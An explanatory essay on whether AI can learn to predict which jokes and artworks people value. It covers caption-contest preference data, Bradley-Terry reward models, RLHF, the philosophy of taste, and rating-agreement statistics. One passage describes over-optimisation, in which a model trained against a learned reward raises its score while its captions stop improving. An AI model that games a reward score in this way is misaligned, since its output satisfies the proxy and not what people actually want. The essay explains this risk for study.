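# Can AI Learn Which Jokes and Artworks People Will Value?

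## What it means to learn a cultural judgement

A cultural judgement is an opinion about the quality of a joke, picture, song or story, such as whether a joke is funny. People make these judgements in seconds and often cannot say what they based them on. Machine-learning researchers try to build models that predict these judgements, mostly by training them on large records of what people chose. One of the largest records comes from a magazine competition.

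Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. The editors pick three finalists from entries that can run to thousands, and readers vote for the winner. In one of these cartoons, by Drew Dernavich, the mugs are far too big. One reader sent in "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." Another sent in "Can you please pass the cow?" and won. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair to make the point that fitting the picture isn't enough, since both captions fit. Both also make the reader take an extra step, so that doesn't explain the result either. The winner has the reader infer that a huge mug needs a huge amount of milk, and so a whole cow. The loser has the reader infer that a huge mug holds a huge amount of coffee, which would prevent sleep.

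Ask which caption is better and you could be asking about any of three things.

*Liking* is how much a given person or group enjoys a work, as their ratings or choices show. A reader who prefers the insomniacs isn't mistaken. Hessel and colleagues make this point too, but add that the people they tested generally preferred the finalists.

*Success* is how well a work does with a real audience, whose members can see what others are choosing. Laughs, sales, streams and votes measure it. The cow joke succeeded in this sense because it won the contest, whatever anyone thinks of the joke.

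*Worth* is how good the joke is, as distinct from how much people like it. Philosophers dispute whether there is any such thing beyond the agreement of well-informed people, but people routinely talk as if there is. One contest finalist, writing in Kenyon Bulletin's *The Cheerful Critic*, recalls her husband warning her that the public doesn't necessarily know what's funny. The warning makes sense only if the public can vote for a caption that isn't the funniest. Another Dernavich cartoon shows two men stuck in a traffic jam, and his own caption was "What if traffic isn't them, Martin. What if traffic is us?" The winning entry was "Try honking again," which its author, in Macmillan's *How It All Began*, calls less philosophical. Plenty of people would still argue about which joke is better, even though one of them won the contest.

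Accuracy also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Hessel and colleagues had three people, two of them co-authors, pick the better caption from each of a series of pairs. Their choices matched the crowd's ratings 83.7% of the time but the editors' selections only 64.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sample is small, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. A model learns a different meaning of "funny" from the editors than from the crowd, and Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' picks as the truth about funniness.

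### From choices to a score

Two common ways to record a judgement are a rating, which puts one work on a scale, and a *preference pair*, which consists of two works and a record of which one a person or group chose. The caption contest has used both. *NEXT data*, a public store of its responses, lists the questions "How funny is this caption?" and "Which caption is funnier?" *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 250 million ratings on over 2.2 million captions.

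Ratings are hard to compare because one reader's "somewhat funny" is another's "funny". Asking people to choose between two options avoids this problem, and developers of language models mostly train on such comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some early projects asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-step scale, then kept only which option they preferred. Researchers can also make pairs from ratings. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired captions from the crowd's top ten with captions from around the thousandth place. Either kind of pair shows only which option did better, and both options may be bad.

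To get from pairs to a score, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every work a number and turns two numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(sA) / (exp(sA) + exp(sB))

Here sA and sB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive before the division. If the cow scores 1.2 and the insomniacs score 0.4, then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49. Dividing 3.32 by the sum, 4.81, gives the cow a 69% chance of winning the comparison.

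Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(sA) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap, sA − sB. The score therefore has no zero point, so we can use it to rank a thousand captions but not to tell whether the best of them would make anyone laugh.

The formula alone can score only works that people have already compared. To score new captions, researchers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and add a small output layer that returns one number instead of the next word. They then train the model on preference pairs. It scores both works in each pair, and the formula turns the scores into a probability that each work wins. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the work people chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the reader picked the cow and 1.17 if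 the reader picked the insomniacs. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average penalty over thousands of pairs or more. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the technique behind many image generators, describes the result as a match between the model's win probabilities and the win rates in the human data.

One of the two assumptions behind giving each work a single score is that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up, and the model has to give A an 83% chance against C. Lambert points out that real preferences may not be this consistent. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of single scores can represent those preferences.

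The other assumption concerns whose preference is being measured. Suppose 69 readers in 100 choose the cow. All 100 might find the captions nearly equal and waver, or 69 might love the cow while the other 31 can't stand it. The fitted gap is 0.8 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on who answered, how often, and how the fitting procedure handled their disagreements, rather than a neutral "human preference". That score may be fine for a magazine choosing next week's winner, but it is a poor guide to what to send the 31 who dislike the cow.

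### Using the score to train another model

A model that scores or ranks works is a *learned judge*. Some learned judges come from the fitting procedure just described, while others are general-purpose chatbots asked which caption is funnier. When developers use a learned judge to train a second model, they call the judge a *reward model* and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

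Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect preference pairs on its answers and fit a reward model to those pairs. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies do the same with pictures. The image generator Midjourney shows users several images for each request, and according to Lambert, the user's choice becomes training data.

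Hessel and colleagues propose running this loop on cartoon captions, using a model that has learned to rank captions as the reward model. People supply the comparisons, but their judgements aren't needed after that. In the last stage, the reward model's score replaces them, and training increases that score whether or not the captions are getting funnier. If training pushes the score far enough, the captions may stop improving or get worse, which is known as over-optimisation.

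### Rules and examples

All of this is a way of telling a machine what people want without writing it down. Writing it down works for some requests but not others, and Lambert's book has an example of each. In the first, a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can check. In the second, Lambert prints two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. No code can judge that, so somebody has to read them.

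Many criteria fall between the letter g and the two poems, in that people can state them in words but no simple program can check them. Developers give lists of such criteria to a language model, which does the grading. They call the list a rubric when it belongs to one task and a constitution when it is a set of general principles. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for an answer about a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count. It also requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity. This second rule works only if the grader already has a decent sense of what is engaging, which it learned from examples.

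Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a measurement on this division in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They compare how well three kinds of model predict the same human verdicts: one restricted to checks that a program can run, one that adds criteria stated in words, and one that also trains directly on the texts and the verdicts. They use the third model's improvement over the second to estimate what the stated criteria leave out. They call this a gap and do not claim that it is tacit knowledge, the philosophers' name for knowing more than one can say. The more modest term *tacit judgement* is enough for most purposes. It means a judgement that a person can make reliably but cannot fully explain or state as rules.

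In a smaller comparison, Zhou and colleagues tried both telling GPT-4o whose taste to imitate and training it on examples from the caption contest. They first wrote nine prompts asking the model to answer as a particular person, such as a literature student or the magazine's former cartoon editor. The best of these, a female lawyer, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 caption pairs. That is only six more correct answers, which could easily be luck when picking the best of nine prompts. They then trained the model on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons. It reached 82.4% on cartoons it had not trained on, compared with 67.3% for the same model with prompting alone on the full test.

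Training a model on examples of the crowd's preferences worked much better than describing the crowd in a persona. But the nine personas that failed described the audience without explaining what it finds funny, so they are weak evidence that no description would have worked. The trained model also has a drawback, because although anyone can run it, people can't inspect it to learn what the crowd likes. People who label pairs also pass on biases unintentionally. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers and certain formatting among the biases that models pick up from the data.

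Learning to judge jokes and artworks raises a problem that also arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Alignment researchers need some form of *value specification*, a way of stating or otherwise conveying those wants to a system, but much of what people want, such as tact or fairness in an unusual case, is easier to recognise than to define. The same is true of what people value in jokes and artworks, where millions of judgements are already on record and mistakes do little harm.

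### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show that some kinds of specification are hopeless in principle, or that "good" and "popular" mean different things. But it can't show how much accuracy a specification loses in practice, since a flawed rule might still get nine verdicts in ten right.

Rating studies measure liking. Researchers have many people judge the same works, ideally more than once, and separate *shared taste*, the part of the ratings people have in common, from *private taste*, the stable part that differs from person to person. The remaining disagreement sets a *ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach. For the readers who split 69 to 31 over the cow, a model guessing what one unknown reader chose can be right at most 69% of the time, by always answering "cow", while a model guessing what the majority chose can be right every time.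 An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the model had to guess.

In a prediction experiment, researchers hide people's verdicts and test whether a model can predict them. Success shows that the works carry information about the verdicts, but not that the model bases its predictions on what people base their judgements on. Hessel and colleagues trained one model on the captions alone, and it matched the editors' choices 64.5% of the time. The three humans, who could see the cartoons, matched them 64.6% of the time. The model had no access to the cartoons, so it couldn't have used the joke's relation to the picture. Human baselines also deserve some suspicion. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), participants answered only fifteen questions per task, so one answer changes a person's score by almost seven percentage points, and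 the one expert was a member of the research team.

Sales and streaming figures measure success directly, by what people spend their own money or time on. They also reflect other influences on success, such as the marketing budget and buyers seeing what was already selling. If a model predicts hits badly, it may be bad at judging songs, or luck may play a large part in which songs sell. It is rarely possible to tell which from sales figures alone.

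In optimisation experiments, researchers select works that a learned judge scores highly, or train a model to produce them, and then ask new human judges about them. A learned judge can do well on ordinary captions and still give a top score to a strange one that no human entrant would have written. A prediction experiment on ordinary captions would not reveal this.

Nobody can measure the worth of a joke or an artwork directly, so the usual approach is to compare experts with crowds. Spangher and colleagues use separate labels for experts, crowds and the gatekeepers who accept or reject each submission, so a magazine's choice of a joke is kept apart from ordinary readers' upvotes. Where experts and crowds disagree, popularity is clearly not the only standard in use. The experts may know something the crowd doesn't, or they may just be a smaller group with its own tastes. Hessel and colleagues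 remark that the crowd's rankings may be the more statistically dependable target, since there are so many more raters than editors. That is a good reason to trust the rankings as a record of what the crowd likes, but it doesn't show that the jokes the crowd prefers are better.

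## Arguments that taste cannot be reduced to rules

The debate over whether experts know something the crowd doesn't began long before caption contests offered a way to check. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume started from two common beliefs that conflict. One is that there is no disputing about taste, because a feeling of pleasure doesn't describe anything outside itself and so can't be false. The other is that some comparisons are ridiculous. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was as bad a mistake as saying a molehill is as high as the mountain on Tenerife.

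He also noticed that everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but critics turn out to mean different things by these words when they discuss a particular book. The museum rubric that asks for engaging language has the same problem, since two graders can accept the rule and still mark the same answer differently.

### Why rules don't have the last word

Some judgements of taste may be better than others even if feelings can't be false, but Hume thought that rules of good writing couldn't finally settle disputes between them. He argued that nobody works out these rules by pure reasoning, and that they are only general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. People's responses can therefore overturn a rule. For example, the Italian poet Ariosto filled his epic with wild fictions and kept interrupting his own stories. Hume believed that readers enjoyed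 him in spite of this, but added that if the interruptions themselves gave pleasure, they wouldn't be faults and the rule against them would be wrong.

Hume did not think every response counts, though. A man with a fever cannot judge flavour, and Hume held that most people have some comparable defect as judges of art. He argued that a good judge needs sound sense, delicate perception, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He concluded that the joint verdict of people with all five is the true standard of taste.

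Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume compares the general rules of art to that key. They help a good critic convince a doubter, but the two men had tasted the leather and the iron correctly before anyone found the key.

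The weak point in Hume's account is how to identify the judges. He calls this a question of fact, and some of it is, since we can find out how many comedies a person has seen and whether she is a friend of the author. Delicacy is harder to check. His best test for it is whether a person responds to the works and principles that many nations and ages have approved, but that is circular, because we need the judges to tell us which works deserve approval. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, adds that readers disagree about what the standard is, since the essay hints at rules, a decision, an ideal spectator and the test of time.

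In *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that the judges are detecting anything. In 1930, he writes, sophisticated people admired Beaux-Arts architecture, and by 1950 they would have laughed at anyone who built it. Human nature doesn't change that fast, but fashion does. He leans towards comparing taste to a priesthood whose members learn made-up rules so thoroughly that seeing one broken upsets them. If he is right, taste has plenty of rules, such as no white socks with black shoes, and the difficulty is that they keep changing. But his examples come mostly from buildings and clothes, where a small group can decide what is respectable. He could be right about those and Hume right about Homer, whom readers had admired for two thousand years.

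Hume's argument poses no problem for machine learning. It implies that a model should be trained on the verdicts of qualified judges, and researchers can test whether such judges agree with each other or with anyone else.

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), went further and denied that other people's verdicts could settle a judgement of beauty. Someone who calls a flower beautiful implies that everyone should agree, but someone who enjoys its smell does not, since the same smell delights one person and gives another a headache. Yet Kant argued that the judgement of beauty rests on the pleasure the speaker feels in this flower, not on any concept the flower falls under. A proof would need such a concept, because its premises would have to be that everything of a certain kind is beautiful and that this flower is of that kind. So no proof can compel anyone to judge the flower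 beautiful.

Kant argues that neither popular approval nor critics' rules can prove that a poem is beautiful. A man who dislikes a poem that a hundred others praise may begin to doubt his own taste, but their praise can't make him find it beautiful. If a critic shows him that the passages he dislikes follow every rule in the textbooks, he will sooner suppose that the rules are wrong than change his judgment. Similarly, a diner who is told that a dish contains only his favourite ingredients still has to taste it to know whether he likes it.

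Combining many judgements of taste doesn't produce another judgement of taste. For Kant, "All tulips are beautiful" is a logical judgement, a generalisation about tulips and how people respond to them. Only someone who looks at a particular tulip and finds it beautiful is making a judgement of taste. A caption model's output is a similar generalisation, since it summarises how people have responded to various kinds of captions. On Kant's argument, this summary could be accurate and still not oblige anyone to laugh.

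### Features that never guarantee the result

Beauty is a very general word. The British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, looked at more specific ones, such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", and asked how they relate to features that anyone can see. By "taste" he meant an ability to notice things, and he set aside both what people like and whether a work is good overall. He suspected that "good" has no conditions of use either, but he didn't argue for that. His argument about the specific words goes like this:

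1. Whether a thing is graceful depends on features that people can detect without taste, such as its lines and colours.
2. If a word has conditions of use, some set of such features is enough to guarantee that the word applies.
3. No set of such features, however long, guarantees that a thing is graceful.
4. So "graceful" has no conditions of use, and nobody can apply it by following rules.

Sibley argues that "graceful" lacks even the loose conditions that govern the use of many other words. The strictest conditions define a word completely, as four equal sides and four right angles define a square. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of conditions, but being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and once a person has enough abilities of this kind, nobody can deny that the word fits. Offer and acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress cancels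 it.

He supports this claim with examples. A pale, slim, gently curved vase may be delicate or insipid, and almost the same features go with both words. A failed picture in the style of Degas can share more visible features with a successful one than either shares with a successful Fragonard. A colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. He says a richer vocabulary wouldn't help, because even if we had a sample of every shade and curve, we couldn't state conditions that guarantee delicacy.

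Sibley does allow rules that exclude some descriptions of a work. A painting that consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish, and a person who thought it might be wouldn't understand the word. A programmer could write a check that rules out such wrong answers, but it could never establish a right one.

Critics still give reasons, which on Sibley's account work by getting someone to look again. The critic points to a patch of colour, tries different metaphors, compares the light to a summer evening in Norfolk, or sweeps an arm. Parents and teachers use the same methods to teach children what "graceful" means.

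In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, tried to explain what learners pick up from a teacher that the teacher can't put into words. He argues that people who use a skill or recognise a face rely on many details while attending to the whole, and that they can report what they attend to but often not what they rely on. He concludes that people know things they cannot tell. The British police, he reports, kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness picked the closest eyes, lips and chin, but the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. A witness who fails to recognise a suspect in a photograph may still pick him out of a line-up.

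Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones. This is better evidence than the everyday cases because the experimenters knew exactly what people were responding to and could check their explanations against it.

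Paying attention to the details can even spoil the performance. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the meaning fades. Explaining a joke often has a similar effect. Polanyi allows that the details can be discovered. Studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and people could readily see the shock syllables once someone had pointed them out. But he argues that people had the ability before anyone analysed it, and that a list of the parts wouldn't be enough to pass it on.

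### What a learner can do without rules

These arguments are mostly about conditions and proofs. A trained network doesn't need anyone to state the conditions, so the arguments don't show that machines can't learn taste.

Sibley denies that pale colour and slim lines guarantee delicacy, but he accepts that they go with it "characteristically". Statistical models use just this kind of association. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pale, slim vases are delicate. A model that labels all of them delicate will be right 80% of the time, even though those features don't guarantee that any particular vase is delicate. Taking the curve of the neck into account might raise the model's accuracy to 90%, and it can be useful without ever reaching 100%.

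Sibley's premise that gracefulness depends on visible features gives some reason to expect a pattern. If the premise is right, two vases that look exactly alike must be equally graceful, at least when the same people see them in the same setting. So some function maps a full description of a vase to how graceful it is. That function may be far too complicated for a person to write down, but a training procedure can approximate it by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

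That such a function exists doesn't make it learnable. A learner has to generalize from the example vases to new ones, which works only if similar vases usually get similar verdicts. Sibley thought a slight change might alter the verdict completely. If slight changes did this constantly, examples would be nearly useless, and people couldn't learn from them either. If they do it occasionally, a model can be right about most works and badly wrong about a few that look much like the rest.

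Sibley imagined a human version of such a model, a man with no taste who hides the fact by working out generalisations from what other people say. The man may often say the right thing, but a small change in an object could ruin his calculations, and "he might as easily have been wrong as right". That claim about accuracy looks too pessimistic for cartoon captions, because the model that Zhou and colleagues trained did far better than guessing on new cartoons. But each test pair matched a very popular caption with a much less popular one, so few pairs tested the small changes Sibley had in mind. A fairer test would change one word of a winning caption so that the joke no longer works, and check whether the model gives it a lower score.

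Polanyi's argument supports learning from examples. When a teacher explains a word by pointing at instances, he says, the pupil has to discover something that the teacher couldn't say. A model trained on labelled examples has to do the same. One of his main examples was recognising faces, and phones now recognise their owners even though no engineer wrote down what distinguishes each owner's face.

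Kant says that taste, more than any other faculty, needs examples of work that people have continued to admire. But he distinguishes between learning from predecessors how to judge for oneself and merely imitating them. Training on preference pairs rewards a model only for matching people's verdicts, so a model could score highly whether it has learned to judge or only to imitate.

### What the work alone leaves out

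The function from visible features to verdicts worked only because we kept the audience and the setting fixed. The American philosopher Kendall Walton argued in "Categories of Art" (1970) that we can't take them for granted. He imagines a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but in relief, so that some have jagged surfaces and others roll like hills. These people would see Picasso's picture as a flat guernica. In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton guesses that it would strike them as cold, lifeless or serene, while we find it violent and dynamic. They would notice its flatness, which we ignore because paintings are generally flat, and ignore its colour patches, which every guernica has.

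Walton calls a feature *standard* for a category if it helps to make a work belong there, and *variable* if it has no bearing on whether the work belongs. Flatness is standard for paintings and variable for guernicas. He argues that the aesthetic properties a work seems to have depend on which of its features are standard or variable for the viewer, and so on the category in which the viewer perceives it. On his account, only some categories are correct for a given work, and facts about the work's origin help to determine which, including what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. He concludes that two objects that look exactly alike can differ in their aesthetic properties, and that nobody can determine those properties by examining the object alone.

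The step about correctness can be disputed. Aesthetics Today's *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) grants that a person might find a cubist painting confused because he takes it for a realistic one, but calls it a fallacy to think that the correct category makes the judgement objective. Even if that objection succeeds, Picasso's picture will still look violent to one audience and serene to another, and anyone who wants to predict their reactions has to know which audience is looking. Predicting what people will like therefore doesn't require correct categories, though claims about worth are harder to defend without them.

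Savcic, a philosopher at the University of Rijeka, applies Walton's theory to pictures from the image generator AICAN. Its developer, Ahmed Elgammal, had assumed in 2017 that pictures count as artworks if they are appealing, novel and indistinguishable from human work. Savcic replies that we can't evaluate AICAN's pictures in the same way as human art, because they lack the facts of origin needed to categorise them correctly. If that is right, blind ratings can't settle the question, because the raters don't know how the images were made.

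The dependence on setting is even easier to see with jokes. "Can you please pass the cow?" is funny under a drawing of enormous mugs and baffling at an ordinary breakfast. A patient can joke about clumsy surgeons, but if the surgeon tells the same joke just before operating, the patient probably won't laugh. A joke that depends on surprise is weaker the second time, even though the words are the same. Hume noticed that comedy doesn't transfer easily between ages and nations. English and French audiences of his day didn't enjoy Terence's *Andria*, in which the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage. He also said that a critic reading an old speech has to imagine being in its original audience.

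Missing context limits any model, however many examples it gets. Suppose a magazine asks readers to choose between joke A and joke B, and half of the readers have heard A before. Among those who haven't, 80% choose A. Among those who have, only 30% do. Overall, A wins 55% of the time. If nobody recorded who had heard A, a model can do no better than predict A for every reader and be right 55% of the time. Another million choices would only make the estimate of that 55% more precise. If the magazine did record who had heard A, the model can predict A for the newcomers and B for the others, and be right 75% of the time.

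Better data can, up to a point, help a statistical model predict which jokes people will value. Developers can include who told each joke, when, and to whom. But they can include only what somebody recorded, and nobody has a list of every joke an audience has heard.

New works are a harder case, because the relevant context may not exist when developers train the model. People who knew only realistic painting would find a cubist picture confused, and a model that learned from their verdicts would mark cubism down. Going by the dates Astral Codex Ten gives, a model fitted to sophisticated opinion about buildings in 1930 would have favoured Beaux-Arts just before that opinion turned. More examples from before the change would have made the model more confident but no more accurate. Human critics had the same past to learn from and could make the same mistake, but some came to admire the new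 buildings by looking at them. A model that learns only from other people's verdicts can't learn to favour them until those verdicts change.

### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Even a model that predicted every verdict correctly might not be judging anything. In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim named the *acquaintance principle*, the view that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object and that people can pass them on only within narrow limits. A woman who has only read the reviews can say that a film is supposed to be hilarious. If she says flatly that it's hilarious, her friends will assume she has seen it and may feel misled when they learn she hasn't. Nobody would object if she said on the same evidence that the film lasts two hours. Philosophers discuss such cases in debates about aesthetic testimony, which concern whether we can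 learn that something is beautiful or funny from another person's word.

Kant had already drawn a similar contrast. If a traveller sees a wood in the distance and everyone else sees a town, he has good reason to doubt his eyes. But he can't base a judgement of beauty on the fact that something pleases other people. On Kant's account that judgement rests on felt pleasure, and a model can calculate a win probability without feeling any, so the probability is not in itself a judgement of beauty.

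Sibley reaches much the same conclusion without relying on pleasure. His man with no taste has guessed that the vase is delicate but hasn't seen its delicacy. Left to himself, the man has no more reason to choose tasteful things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. Sibley suggests exposing him by telling him that a clumsy object is delicate and making up an explanation, since he won't be able to detect the deception.

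However, people rely on aesthetic testimony all the time. They buy tickets because a friend laughed, and they believe that lost Greek paintings were beautiful because ancient writers said so. Even Kant allows that other people's disagreement can rightly make us doubt our own judgement, which is hard to explain if their verdicts are no evidence at all. Hume holds that the verdicts of good judges are the best evidence there is, because their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Someone who has heard very little opera would do better to trust them than her own first impression.

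Defenders of the acquaintance principle can accept that a friend's word gives us knowledge that the film is funny, and hold only that we shouldn't then present this as our own judgement. This weaker principle is compatible with predictions, as long as nobody presents them as judgements. It seems the most defensible version because it explains why the woman's friends feel misled without implying that it is irrational to buy a ticket on a recommendation.

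Some models also have more than second-hand evidence to go on. The caption-only model that Hessel and colleagues trained had no access to the drawing. A model has something closer to first-hand acquaintance if it also takes in the drawing and the score it gives the joke falls when the drawing is replaced with one that ruins it. That would matter a lot to Sibley, who treats taste as an ability to notice things. Kant would also require the model to take pleasure in the joke.

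A magazine with thousands of entries to sort can ignore these arguments because it only needs a good forecast of what readers will enjoy. The distinction between predicting readers' taste and judging captions matters when the model and the readers disagree. The readers are right about what they like, so the forecast is wrong. When they are deciding which caption is better, a second judge who got the joke might point out something they missed, but a mistaken forecast of their verdict gives them no reason to change it.

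## Rating studies: how far people agree with one another

How well a magazine can forecast what its readers will enjoy depends on the readers as well as the model. If readers disagree with one another, or change their minds from week to week, no model can match every judgment.

A model's maximum possible accuracy depends on whose choice it has to predict. If 70% of an audience prefers joke A to joke B, the maximum is 70% for the choice of a member it knows nothing about and 100% for the majority's choice.

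Many datasets fall between these two cases because a small panel decides the right answer. If five people from this audience vote, A wins about 84% of the time. A model that knew the audience's taste perfectly would score about 84%, and the other 16% of its answers would be marked wrong only because the panel was so small.

The highest accuracy a model can reach in guessing individual choices between two jokes is the average size of the majority across all the pairs. If one pair splits people 95 to 5 and another splits them 55 to 45, the ceiling is 75%. Researchers can therefore raise a model's accuracy by picking pairs that people agree on. Zhou and colleagues' caption pairs probably had this effect, because the captions in each pair differed widely in popularity.

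A model that has information about the person can do better than 70%. If it could identify everyone in the 30%, it could predict every choice correctly, as long as people chose consistently. If they picked their usual favourite only nine times in ten, it would be right 90% of the time. So the value of information about the person depends on how much of the disagreement is stable.

### Separating private taste from noise

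Psychologists worked out how to measure how far people's tastes agree by studying faces. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) criticized his colleagues for claiming that people agree about who is attractive when most of their studies had asked each person to rate each face only once. In his example, three faces, Peter, Paul and Mary, have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, but Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7. If Anne rates them only once, we can't tell whether she finds Mary more attractive than others do or whether the 7 was a chance variation. If she rates them again and keeps giving Mary a 7, we can attribute the difference to her taste.

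The method divides the variance, which measures how spread out the ratings are. Some faces have higher average ratings than others, and this part of the variance is shared taste. Private taste is the part that arises when people rate particular faces higher or lower than the average rater does, and do so again when they rate the same faces a second time. Differences that don't recur the second time are noise.

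A fourth part is harder to classify. Jessica gives the three faces 1, 2 and 3, so she ranks them as the average rater does but scores them all lower. She may use the scale more severely, or she may like all three faces less. Hönekopp did the calculation under both interpretations.

In his first experiment, about thirty people rated black-and-white photographs of 77 strangers from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order. Shared taste accounted for 34.0% of the variance, private taste for 32.7%, differences in how generous people were overall for 12.6%, and noise for 18.2%. Most of the rest came from people being more generous in one session than in the other.

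Correlations show the same pattern. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation. Two different people's ratings correlated at about 0.40 on average, while one person's ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.74. People agreed with themselves much more than with each other, as you would expect if some taste is private. If both figures had been 0.40, all the stable taste would have been shared, and the remaining variation would have been noise.

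Given these shares, a model that gives each face a single score could explain at most 34% of the variance in these ratings. A model that also accounted for each rater's private taste and general severity could explain up to about 79%. No model could predict the remaining fifth from the face and the rater alone.

Hönekopp ran two more experiments, one with 60 Asian, Black and white faces and a similarly mixed group of 31 raters, and the other with 54 faces and 100 students. Private taste made up 49%, 56% and 44% of the stable differences in ratings in the three experiments, excluding differences in how severe the raters were.

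The private share of taste in faces depends heavily on which faces people see, so the figure of one half doesn't apply to faces in general. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%. With only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35%. The share changed mainly because the faces differed more or less in average appeal, while the amount of private taste hardly changed.

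The same should apply to captions. People readily agree that most of the thousands of entries are worse than the three finalists. The finalists probably differ much less in average appeal, so private taste should account for more of the disagreement about which of them is best. A model could therefore be very good at rejecting bad entries but little help in choosing the winner.

### Weak agreement, reliable averages

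If two people agree so little, it may seem odd that a crowd's average is worth predicting. The Spearman–Brown formula explains why it is. It gives the reliability of an average, meaning the correlation we should expect between the average from one group of raters and the average from another group of the same size:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters in each group and r is the typical correlation between two raters. If r is only 0.3 and there are 20 raters, the numerator is 20 × 0.3 = 6 and the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the reliability is about 0.90. Averaging raises reliability because every rating contains the same shared taste, while private tastes and mistakes differ from person to person and largely cancel out.

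One dataset can show both that two people barely agree and that the average rating is predictable, because the averages of two groups can match closely even when individuals don't. Hönekopp's colleagues had mistakenly cited the reliability of group averages as evidence that individuals agree. He points out that 80 raters who correlate at only 0.10 would still produce averages with a reliability of 0.90.

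Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, describe an earlier experiment in which listeners rated pop singing performances. Agreement between individuals was very low, at 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the average ratings from a German group and an American group correlated highly.

A model's score also depends on whether we compare its predictions with one person's ratings or with an average of many people's. Suppose a model has learned the shared taste perfectly but nothing about individual tastes. Its correlation with one person's ratings will be the square root of r, or about 0.55 when r is 0.3. Its correlation with the average of 20 people's ratings will be the square root of 0.90, or about 0.95.

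Researchers can easily make a model look better than people by mixing up the two tests. In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) asked five people with design training to compare the creativity of computer-generated pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. Creativity is different from liking, but the statistics work the same way. Their rankings correlated with each other at 0.65 for overall creativity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same instructions, reached 0.68, and Han and colleagues remark that this exceeded the agreement between humans.

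But they compared Gemini with the average of all five people, and compared the people only with each other. If two people correlate at 0.65, one of them should correlate at about 0.76 with the average of the other four. By that fairer standard, Gemini did worse than a typical annotator. It may have done better than a typical annotator on the creativity of surface textures, where people correlated at only 0.46 with each other. A typical annotator should reach about 0.60 against the other four, and Gemini scored 0.74. These are rough figures from five people, so neither result is strong evidence.

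### Faces, landscapes and paintings

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about images of faces and landscapes than about images of buildings and artworks. Different people rated each category. Bruder and colleagues later recalculated the agreement from the published data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Agreement was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for building interiors, 0.38 for building exteriors and 0.31 for artworks.

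These figures overstate how well individuals agree with one another, because a person usually agrees more with an average than with another individual. Squaring them roughly estimates the agreement between two people, which is about 0.7 for faces and only 0.1 for artworks.

Vessel and colleagues found that people were about as consistent with themselves in every category, so the low figure for artworks probably came from differences in taste rather than careless clicking.

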